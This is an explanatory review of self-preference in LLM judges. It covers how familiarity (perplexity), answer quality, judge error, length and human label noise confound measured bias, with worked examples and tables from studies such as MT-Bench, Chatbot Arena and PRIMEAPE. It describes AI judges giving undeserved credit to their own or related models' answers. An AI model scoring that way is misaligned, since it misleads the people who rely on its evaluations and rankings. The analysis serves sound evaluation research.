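# Familiarity, perplexity and quality as confounds in measured AI self-preference

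## What self-preference is and what can be mistaken for it

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the answers of language models or chooses the better of two. Self-preference is the tendency of such a judge to favour answers it wrote itself. It matters because the judge is often also one of the models being evaluated. Self-preference can be justified, because a strong model's answers may be better and a fair judge would favour them too. Self-preference bias is the part that the quality of the answers does not justify, and it is hard to separate from the rest.

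### How an LLM judge works, and where people use one

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the set-ups that later studies still use. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score, such as a mark out of ten. Either prompt can also include a reference solution. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer, but its scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift more when the judge changes.

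Verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked three judges to compare the two very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is position swapping, where every comparison is run a second time with the order reversed. Studies combine the two runs differently. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when both orders agreed, whereas *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counted a win when one order gave a clear verdict and the other a tie. The stricter rule produces more ties, so self-win rates from different papers are not directly comparable. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found order sensitivity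 in recent judges that handle images as well as text.

Benchmarks are the most common use of LLM judges. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge and ranks OpenAI's models alongside those of competitors. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorted 49 articles by use and found 37 on evaluation and benchmarking, nine in which the judge was part of a multi-agent system, and three in which its scores were the reward for training another model. That last use is rare in the sample but carries a particular risk, because training pushes the new model towards whatever the judge favours.

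Developers also use judges for oversight. Anthropic has used Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests, to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a separate judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

### What a self-win rate leaves out

Suppose a model and a rival answer the same 100 questions, and the model, acting as judge, picks its own answer 70 times. If its answer was better on exactly those 70 questions, every verdict was correct and the judge is unbiased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that beats a much weaker rival every time may rightly choose itself 100% of the time.

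An experimenter therefore needs a gold label, the verdict that counts as correct for each pair. It can come from people, an answer key, running code or a panel of other models. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the rate at which the judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which its answer is better according to the gold label. The table applies this definition to three invented judges, each of which wrote the better answer on 70 of 100 questions.

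| Judge | Own answer picked when better (of 70) | Own answer picked when worse (of 30) | Self-win rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Picks itself seven times in ten, whatever the answers | 49 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| Correct when its own answer is better, guesses otherwise | 70 | 15 | 85% | +15 points |

The judge that ignores the answers also has a bias of zero, because its 21 undeserved wins cancel the 21 deserved wins it withheld. A net figure can hide many bad judgments, so several studies separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge picks its own better answer, from harmful self-preference, where it picks its own worse one.

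Gold labels also contain errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human verdicts can be unreliable because annotators have biases, disagree with each other, and may struggle to assess long or specialised output. In Zheng and colleagues' data, human experts agreed with each other on 81% of the first-turn comparisons in which both chose a winner.

Papers still report raw preferences, sometimes with a warning. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4's probability of choosing a given answer was 0.749 higher when GPT-4 had written it. They caution that this figure does not account for quality and does not show that GPT-4 judged unfairly.

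In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared model judges with human ones using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. They put the questions to six models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight human experts, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Compared with the human votes, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, which self-interest alone does not easily explain.

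Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the effect, but wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias" because the data were limited and the differences small. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting evaluation results, drew a firmer conclusion from the same released judgements. It reported that GPT-4 matched the experts closely but seemed to prefer its own model's responses, and recommended telling users about this "slight bias". Zheng and colleagues' caution seems better founded. They also explained that a controlled study is hard because nobody can easily rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

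### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for a model preferring its own answers is that they are better. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies found stronger self-preference in larger and more capable models. This pattern would appear if such models write better answers and can tell that they are better, but also if they are more biased. Without gold labels, the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

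A judge may instead favor text because it is familiar. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as giving higher scores to text that resembles what they would generate, in effect treating likelihood as quality. On this account, a judge scores its own answers highly because they are predictable to it, and it should score another model's answers just as highly if they are equally predictable.

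Judge error on hard questions is a less obvious confound. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 had written none of these answers, so self-preference cannot have caused these errors. In at least one case it misgraded an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately, apparently because the answers in the prompt misled it.

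Errors like these can be mistaken for self-preference because a model tends to judge badly on the same questions it answers badly. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who could not solve a problem in a written exam and now sees it as multiple choice. The student may guess or rely on superficial cues. The guessing judge in the table reaches a self-win rate of 85% and a bias of 15 points, although it has no preference for its own work.

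A judge may also favour an answer because the answer is its own. To do this, it needs some sign that it wrote the answer, either a name in the prompt or features of the text that it can recognise. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported a correlation between self-recognition and self-preference in news summarisation. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model might find predictable text both easier to recognise as its own and better in quality.

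What counts as "self" is partly a matter of definition. Chen and colleagues count only answers the judge itself generated, but acknowledge a broader usage that includes similar text by others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) separates self-preference from family preference, where a judge favours related models, and studies family preference with judges that never score their own output.

### Perplexity

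Familiarity needs a measure, and the usual one is perplexity. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

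Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model assigns to token i, given the tokens before it. When the text is an answer, the model also conditions on the question.

Suppose each word in "The sky is blue" is one token, and a model assigns the four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.625. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 0.470, which average 0.693. The exponential of 0.693 is 2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words.

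If the sentence instead reads "The sky is bronze", and the model gives "bronze" a probability of 0.001, the last term rises to 6.908, the average to 2.303, and the perplexity to 10, five times its earlier value. A poet might still prefer this sentence, and a popular falsehood in ordinary wording can have very low perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a particular model predicts a text, so a different model would give a different number.

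A model's own output usually has low perplexity under that model because the model chooses tokens from its own probabilities, so likely tokens appear often and unlikely ones rarely. Another model chooses from different probabilities and will sometimes produce a word that has low probability under the first model. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' own responses with other models' responses for every judge whose perplexities they could compute, and each judge's own responses had lower average perplexity.

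A judge's own text is not always the most predictable to it. Suppose a judge gives probability 0.6 to one phrasing and 0.4 to another, and picks between them at random in those proportions. Its own choices then have an average perplexity of about 1.96. A rival that always uses the likelier phrasing has a perplexity of about 1.67 under the judge's probabilities, so the rival's text is more predictable to the judge than the judge's own. Familiarity and authorship usually coincide, but experiments can use the cases where they don't to separate their effects.

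Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges reward predictable text because of how they are trained. Training lowers a model's perplexity first on a large body of text and then on example dialogues. Text with high perplexity is therefore probably unlike most of what the model has seen, and may come from a field it understands poorly.

### Changing the author while holding quality fixed

An experimenter can tell the four explanations apart by changing an answer's author while keeping its quality the same. One way is to replace the judge's own answer with a proxy answer that another model wrote and that has the same gold label. Another is to keep the text and change only the name attached to it.

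| Explanation | Another model's answer of equal quality | Same text, different name |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | No change in the vote | No change |
| Familiar text | Support falls if the new text is less predictable to the judge | No change |
| Judge error on hard questions | The same mistakes, equally often | No change |
| Favour for oneself as author | Support falls, even if the new text is equally predictable | Support falls when the judge's own name is removed |

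On the 30 questions where its answer was worse, the guessing judge picked its own answer 15 times. If it also picks the proxy answers 15 times, the surplus is zero and error explains all 15 votes for itself. If it had picked its own answer 21 times and the proxies 15 times, error would not explain six of those 21 votes.

Those six votes would still not show that the judge favours itself, because the proxy answers, besides coming from another source, may have been less familiar to the judge. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter has to match perplexity too, or change the author label while keeping the text the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels shift scores on identical text, which familiarity cannot explain. This effect is weaker evidence about ordinary benchmarks, though, where the judge usually sees no names and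 would have to recognise its own writing.

Whether a judge gives its own answers undeserved credit is a separate question from why it does so. If its answers are better, the credit is deserved and the judge isn't biased. Familiarity can explain a bias but doesn't rule it out, because preferring a worse answer is unfair to the better one even if the judge was responding only to predictable wording.

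Definitions of self-preference in the literature differ on whether judge error counts. Wataoka and colleagues measure departures from human verdicts, so by their measure the guessing judge is biased. It is not biased by the definition of Roytburg and colleagues, who count only the extra probability that a judge gives to its own inferior answer over an equally inferior one by another model. Under either definition, someone who runs a leaderboard has reason to care about the undeserved credit, because it distorts the ranking.

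Someone who wants to remove measured self-preference needs to know its cause. Hiding the authors' names does not make wording less predictable or help a judge that cannot follow the mathematics. In the grading test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's failures fell from 14 in 20 to three in 20 when it first solved each problem on its own and then received that solution in the prompt as a reference.

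## Judges compared with human votes

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so the obvious gold label is a human vote. Zheng and colleagues released two collections of such votes in 2023. One contains the expert votes on MT-Bench. The other, much larger, comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

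### The equal-opportunity metric

Wataoka and colleagues built a measure of self-preference bias on the Arena votes. They borrowed it from equal opportunity, a definition of fairness that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed for classifiers in 2016. Under this definition, a program that screens job applicants is fair if qualified applicants from two groups have the same chance of passing. In the present case the judge does the screening, the answers that people preferred are the qualified applicants, and the author of the answer is the group. The metric compares the judge's agreement with people on its own wins and on its losses:

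$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other})$$

A judge that always picks its own answer scores 1, and a judge that undervalues its own work scores below 0. Of the three invented judges in the previous section, the one that is always correct scores 0, the guessing judge scores 0.5, and the one that ignores the answers scores 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3), although its net bias was zero. A judge that tosses a coin also scores 0, so a score of 0 does not show that a judge is accurate.

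Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 Arena dialogues, each with a question, two answers from different models and a human label. As judges, they chose eight models whose answers were already in the data: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, all from 2023 or earlier. Each judge generated an explanation and then a verdict. The researchers computed a score for each answer from the probabilities the judge assigned to "A" and "B" in its verdict, and averaged the scores over both orders of the answers. They dropped replies that did not follow the format.

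GPT-4 had by far the highest bias, at 0.520, followed by Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B. The other judges were fairly close to zero, with oasst-pythia, dolly and stablelm slightly negative.

### Two readings of GPT-4's votes

GPT-4's figure rests on 2,238 pairs in which one answer was its own and people chose a winner.

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
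| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (0.945). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 (0.425), below the 0.5 expected from random choice. The standard error of the lower rate is about 0.03, so sampling error doesn't explain the 0.520 gap.

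The totals look much less worrying. People chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of the pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, a difference of only 2.3 points.

Both figures come from the same 268 disagreements. In 160 of them GPT-4 preferred its own response while people preferred the other model's, and in the other 108 the preferences were reversed. GPT-4 therefore gave itself a net 52 more wins than people did, which is 2.3% of the 2,238 pairs and the difference between the two win rates. The metric instead calculates a separate disagreement rate for each human preference. GPT-4 disagreed with people in 57.6% of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other model and in 5.5% of the 1,960 where they preferred GPT-4, a difference of 52.0 percentage points. Each disagreement in the smaller group therefore counts about seven times as much. If GPT-4 had disagreed with people 108 times in each direction,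 its win rate would have matched the human one exactly, but the metric would still have been 0.33.

Both figures are correct. Someone who ranks models by their average win rate over these pairs would see GPT-4 gain about two points. The effect is larger for the maker of a rival model, because GPT-4 denied its competitors 160 of the 278 wins that people gave them. GPT-4's judgments also added little information about its own losses. They agreed with people in 88.0% of all pairs, while always picking GPT-4's answer would have agreed in 87.6%.

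A measure of this kind need not depend on how often the model wins. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) applies the same equal-opportunity definition to language models that screen résumés, with 18 annotators from the recruiting platform Prolific to say which résumé in a pair is better. It adds a version based on a regression, in which a coefficient β₁ captures the pull of authorship at constant quality:

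$$\text{Bias} = \frac{e^{\beta_1}}{1+e^{\beta_1}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_1}}$$

This is the gap between the judge's chance of choosing its own text and its chance of choosing an equally good alternative. A coefficient of 1 gives a gap of 0.46 (0.73 minus 0.27), whether the model usually wins or usually loses. However, the regression needs a good measure of quality, because any part of quality that the measure misses can end up in β₁.

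### What random errors in the votes can do

Wataoka and colleagues acknowledge that the equal-opportunity definition is not ideal when the ground truth already favours one group. Random mistakes in the votes are also enough to cause problems, even if the votes favour neither group.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's answer is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and that the model, acting as judge, gets every pair right. People vote correctly except for random errors in 10% of pairs. The model loses 90 wins and gains 10 through these errors, so people credit it with 820 wins. The judge agrees with 810 of them, a rate of 0.988. People credit the other answers with 180 wins, and the judge agrees with 90 of those, a rate of 0.500. The metric, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.49 even though the judge has no bias and makes no errors.

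The gap arises because a model that nearly always wins has few true losses, and a modest error rate in the human votes adds as many false ones. The simpler comparison of win rates is also distorted, since the judge's 90% is eight points above the human 82% even though the judge has no bias.

The effect reverses for a weak model. If its answer is truly better in 10% of pairs and everything else stays the same, the metric gives −0.49. The effect that produces part of GPT-4's positive score could therefore also produce the slightly negative scores of oasst-pythia, dolly and stablelm, if those small models lost most of their comparisons.

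Voter errors alone would not produce GPT-4's exact counts, because a perfect judge would rarely reject its own answer where people preferred it, and GPT-4 did so 108 times. Random errors by both voters and GPT-4 could produce them without any bias. If GPT-4's answer was truly better in 94.4% of pairs, people erred at random in 7.7% of them, and GPT-4 erred at random and independently in 5.1%, the expected table matches the real one to within one pair. This match is not evidence that these assumptions are true, because three adjustable numbers can fit many tables of this size, and a biased judge would fit too. An observer who has only the four counts therefore cannot tell whether GPT-4 is biased.

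### How often people agree with each other

A human error rate of 7.7% is not far-fetched. The 81% agreement among Zheng and colleagues' experts points to a higher one. If each expert errs independently with probability e, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.106$$

That is more than one in ten votes by people whom Zheng and colleagues considered more skilled than ordinary crowdworkers. The rate for Arena visitors is unknown because only the person who asked each question votes on the answers.

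Other data sets give similar figures. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, found nearly 80% agreement among annotators who compared two answers to each of 300 prompts and could declare a tie. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had new annotators relabel pairs that people had already checked. Without help from a language model, the new annotators reproduced the original label for 81% of the uncontroversial pairs and 76% of the controversial ones.

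When an MT-Bench expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Perhaps a third of GPT-4's apparent errors were therefore hasty human votes, but GPT-4's explanations may just have been persuasive. If researchers accept such revisions, GPT-4 influences the gold labels used to evaluate it.

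Errors are more common on pairs that are hard to separate, but the calculation above assumes that they fall evenly on all pairs. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 and the experts agreed in about 70% of non-tied cases when two models had similar win rates, and in nearly 100% when one was far stronger. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern when 13 models and several people coded texts according to written instructions. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models' agreement with a held-out human coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that people disagreed about.

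A strong model probably loses mostly close contests. As a judge, it will match human votes less often on those contests than on its easy wins, whoever wrote the answers. Close contests therefore raise the equal-opportunity metric of self-preference even if every human vote is sound.

Some researchers doubt that disagreement between people is error. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats differences between experts as something an evaluation should study, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that choosing between two answers reduces real differences of opinion to one label. If six people in ten prefer one answer, a judge that sides with the other four hasn't made a mistake in the way that a judge of arithmetic can. On such pairs, self-preference bias would have to mean something weaker. It could mean, for instance, that the judge sides with the minority more often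 when the minority prefers the judge's own answer, which can't be detected from a single vote per pair.

Much practical work sets these doubts aside. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes Arena votes as the truth, measures GPT-4.1-mini's errors as a judge on a tenth of the data, and uses them to correct the win rates of six models on the rest. The raw judgments could put models in the wrong order, and the correction brought the ranking closer to that of the human votes. This procedure is sensible for predicting how Arena users will vote, but it transfers any mistake or prejudice of those users into the corrected figures.

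### Tone, length and ties

Averaging many votes removes random errors but not a shared preference for a certain kind of answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, while another group marked ten kinds of error. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating the most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source material lowered it much less.

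Hosking and colleagues then told the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the raters. They carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more confident, but the missed errors are harder to explain that way.

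If a judge's own answers are hedged and a rival's are bold, voters who like boldness will prefer the rival too often, and a judge unaffected by tone will appear to favour itself. Wataoka and colleagues give an example that could be read this way. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer explained that it could not see the objects around the user before listing some, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues consider both answers high quality and attribute the difference to style and policy. The human preference seems reasonable here, because the disclaimer was of no use to anyone who wanted a list, but it is a preference about manner, and GPT-4's vote did not contradict any fact.

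Presentation can also change scores a lot with little change in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MT-Bench score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that the training had quickly taught the model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and that people roughly prefer too. Some of the gain was surely real, since the original model had no training in conversation and a usable answer is better than an unusable one.

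The evidence on length is mixed. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers its annotators preferred and those they rejected. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with human verdicts in seven languages, found that people favoured the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and LLM judges in 64.9%, after adjusting for ties. The human figure ranged from 52.7% in Norwegian to 77.0% in Hindi. On overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the two answers were similar in length, but when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it by nine points more than people did.

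Comparison with human votes corrects for a judge's preference for long answers only to the extent that people share it. If a judge prefers long answers more strongly than people do and also writes them, the excess preference will appear as self-preference.

When Zheng and colleagues counted ties as a possible verdict, agreement between experts in the first turn fell from 81% to 63%, compared with 33% for random votes. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, people called a tie in 13.8% of comparisons on overall quality, 72.4% on truthfulness and 94.6% on safety. The LLM judges called ties far less often. When people called a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

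The table for GPT-4 contains only pairs in which people preferred one answer. This leaves out the cases that could reveal most about favouritism, where people thought the two answers equally good but GPT-4's score still favoured one. If GPT-4 had chosen its own answer in 80% of those cases, its strength as a writer would not have explained this well.

### Subtracting the votes of unrelated judges

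*PRIMEAPE* also tests self-preference by comparing a judge with both human votes and other judges. Five models each answered every instruction, which gives ten pairs per instruction. The English part used GPT-4-0613, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-70B. The parts in French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small and Gemma-2-27B. Annotators rejected some comparisons, which left 2,205 on 243 instructions. For each comparison, one annotator chose an answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and gave reasons. A reviewer then checked the work. No two people labelled the same pair independently, so the benchmark has no figure for human agreement.

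Twelve LLM judges saw every pair of answers in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more each of the six GPT, Claude and Llama judges favoured a related model's answers than the annotators did. They then subtracted the corresponding figure for six control judges from other families: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4-mini and three Qwen models.

Suppose people favour a model's answers in 50% of comparisons, the related judge in 65% and the control judges in 57%. The related judge is 15 points above the human figure and the controls are 7 points above it, which leaves 8 points of self-preference. Subtracting 57 from 65 gives the same result, because the human figure is subtracted from both and cancels out. The cancellation is exact when all the judges have given usable verdicts on the same comparisons. Some verdicts were missing in the real data, so there it is only approximate.

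This cancels the human figure, along with the effects of random slips, a preference for confident prose and the coarseness of a single vote, which are the same in both terms. It also cancels any leaning that the related judge and the controls share. These shared leanings are considerable. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the annotators, another of the five also disagreed on 69% of the same comparisons. The quality confound shrinks as well, because good answers should also win votes from the controls.

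The comparison then depends on how well the control judges assess quality. If the related judge correctly detects merit that the controls miss, it will appear to favour its family. Two of the controls, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among the three weakest judges and often failed to give a readable verdict. Outside English, the competitors include Gemma, which Google makes, as it does Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini favoured Gemma as a judge, it would give fewer votes to the other competitors and so slightly raise their measured self-preference.

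The table below shows the results averaged over the five criteria. Its last column ranks the related model's average answer length among the five competitors, based on the benchmark's length statistics.

| Judge | Related model | Self-preference in points (95% interval) | Length of the related model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 (3.9 to 6.7) | Longest in all six languages |
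| GPT-5 | GPT-4-0613 (English) | +11.0 (8.8 to 13.4) | Shortest |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | +10.0 (8.4 to 11.5) | Longest in all six languages |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4-0613 (English) | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.2) | Shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 (5.3 to 10.1) | Shortest or nearly so |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus (English) | +6.3 (5.0 to 7.7) | Second shortest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Itself | −3.2 (−5.6 to −1.1) | Second to fourth longest |
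| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B (English) | +5.3 (3.7 to 7.0) | Longest |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | −1.3 (−4.1 to 1.2) | Second to fourth longest |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B (English) | +6.2 (4.5 to 8.0) | Longest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | +5.3 (3.0 to 8.0) | Second to fourth longest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B (English) | +5.2 (2.6 to 7.8) | Longest |

The effect was clearly positive in nine of the twelve combinations. On average it was largest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and smallest for safety (1.7). A model judged its own answers in only two rows of the table, and the rest show family preference. In those two rows, GPT-4o-mini favoured itself by ten points and Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured itself.

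Length accounts for much of the pattern. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest preference for long answers of the twelve judges, at 11.3 points above the human rate. It favoured its own answers, which were the longest, and disfavoured those of GPT-4-0613, which were the shortest. In English, GPT-5 had a weaker preference for long answers than people did, and it strongly favoured GPT-4-0613. The three Llama judges' preference for longer English answers was more than ten points above the human rate, compared with an average of 6.5 points for the controls. All three favoured Llama-3-70B, which wrote the longest answers in that part. The double subtraction removes only the preference for length that the controls share. Length and content vary together in these answers, so the pattern can't prove that length was the cause, but it makes a preference for related models as such a less convincing explanation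 of these rows.

This explanation does not fit the two Claude rows well. Claude Sonnet 4 generally preferred longer answers than people did, yet it favoured short answers from other Claude models by six to eight points. This could result from a real preference for its own model family, from phrasing that is more predictable to Claude Sonnet 4 than to the controls, or from greater skill at judging concise answers.

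A regression that includes both length and family could separate their effects. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* presents a framework that estimates model quality and judge bias together, and can simulate how far judges and people would agree without a given bias. It demonstrates the method on simulated examples. Applied to the *PRIMEAPE* verdicts, this kind of model could estimate how much of GPT-4o-mini's ten points remains after accounting for its preference for long answers.

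## Do judges favour text they find predictable?

The Arena judges were not told which model had written each answer, so any preference for their own answers must have come from something in the text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed low perplexity as the cause.

### Win rates at equal perplexity

To test the idea, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of every answer under the judge's probabilities, given the user's prompt. They sorted the pairs of answers into bins by the difference in perplexity between answer A and answer B. In each bin they calculated how often the judge chose answer A and how often people did.

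The human rate controls for quality, because predictable answers may be better, in which case people should also choose them more often. In an invented example, people choose answer A in 60% of the pairs in a bin where A is much more predictable than answer B, and the judge chooses A in 75%. Quality as people see it accounts for 10 of the judge's 25 percentage points above an even split, and the other 15 are the judge's excess preference for predictable text.

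The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which left six judges. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b all favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, while stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b showed no clear tendency. The paper is inconsistent about dolly-v2-12b, since stablelm is the only exception given in the main text but dolly is also listed as one in the graph's caption.

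In a second comparison, the researchers separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from the pairs in which other models had written both answers. They compared win rates for the judge's own answers and for other models' answers at the same difference in perplexity. The two rates were similar for every judge except dolly and stablelm, so the researchers concluded that perplexity, not authorship, drives the verdicts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarises this conclusion by describing a judge's preference for its own output as a special case of familiarity.

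GPT-4 is a serious omission because it had by far the highest bias on the equal-opportunity metric. Of the four judges that fit the account, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had a marked bias on that metric. Vicuna-7B scored close to zero and oasst-pythia slightly below it, although both favoured predictable text and found their own text more predictable than others' text. If familiarity produces self-preference, these two should have shown some. The metric pushes weak models towards negative scores, so it may have hidden a real bias in them, but in that case their scores still can't support the account.

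To cover stronger models, Wataoka and colleagues had judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including Llama 3.1, evaluate the existing Arena answers. All of these judges responded to differences in perplexity more than people did. The Arena data contained no human votes on answers by these models, so no pair included the judge's own text. The check therefore extends the finding about predictable text to stronger judges, but it does not test whether authorship matters once perplexity is equal.

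Wataoka and colleagues suspect that high perplexity marks text from fields where a judge's knowledge is poor. They note that GPT-4's bias, the largest they measured, is hard to explain this way because GPT-4 has good knowledge of many fields. In the cases they inspected, GPT-4 and the human voters usually disagreed about style, such as whether to state one's premises before answering, and seldom about a clear factual error. They suggest that GPT-4 favours answers that follow the policies it was trained to follow. Such answers may also have low perplexity for GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

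Random errors in the human votes weaken the first comparison, as they do the equal-opportunity metric. They pull the human rate in every bin towards 50%, so an accurate judge's curve is steeper than the human one even without bias. This explanation fits Llama 3.1 better than Vicuna-7B, a weak judge whose random errors should have flattened its curve.

The second comparison leaves out the human votes. It shows that a judge chose its own answers about as often as other models' answers of similar perplexity, but not how often it should have. For example, in one perplexity bin, people might choose the judge's own answers 40% of the time and other models' answers 55% of the time, while the judge chooses each 60% of the time. The judge would then overrate its own answers by 20 percentage points and the others by five, even though its two rates are equal. If a model writes better answers than its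 rivals at the same perplexity, equal rates would mean that it undervalues its own answers relative to theirs.

### Summaries that the judge cannot have written

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), did include GPT-4. It used SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the same summaries, grouped them by rating, and averaged the perplexity of each group. GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable, so they computed perplexity with the closest available match, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003.

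The results for coherence show the pattern most clearly. GPT-4 gave no summary the lowest rating.

| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Summary perplexity, grouped by experts' rating | Article perplexity, grouped by GPT-4's rating | Article perplexity, grouped by experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
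| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Between a rating of 2 and a rating of 5, average perplexity fell by 2.81 when GPT-4 did the rating and by only 0.44 when experts did. On relevance, the drops were 2.02 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the experts. On fluency, they were almost equal, at 1.44 and 1.32. Experts therefore also give higher ratings to predictable prose when they are asked how well the sentences read. GPT-4 appears to do this much more than the experts when asked about structure and content.

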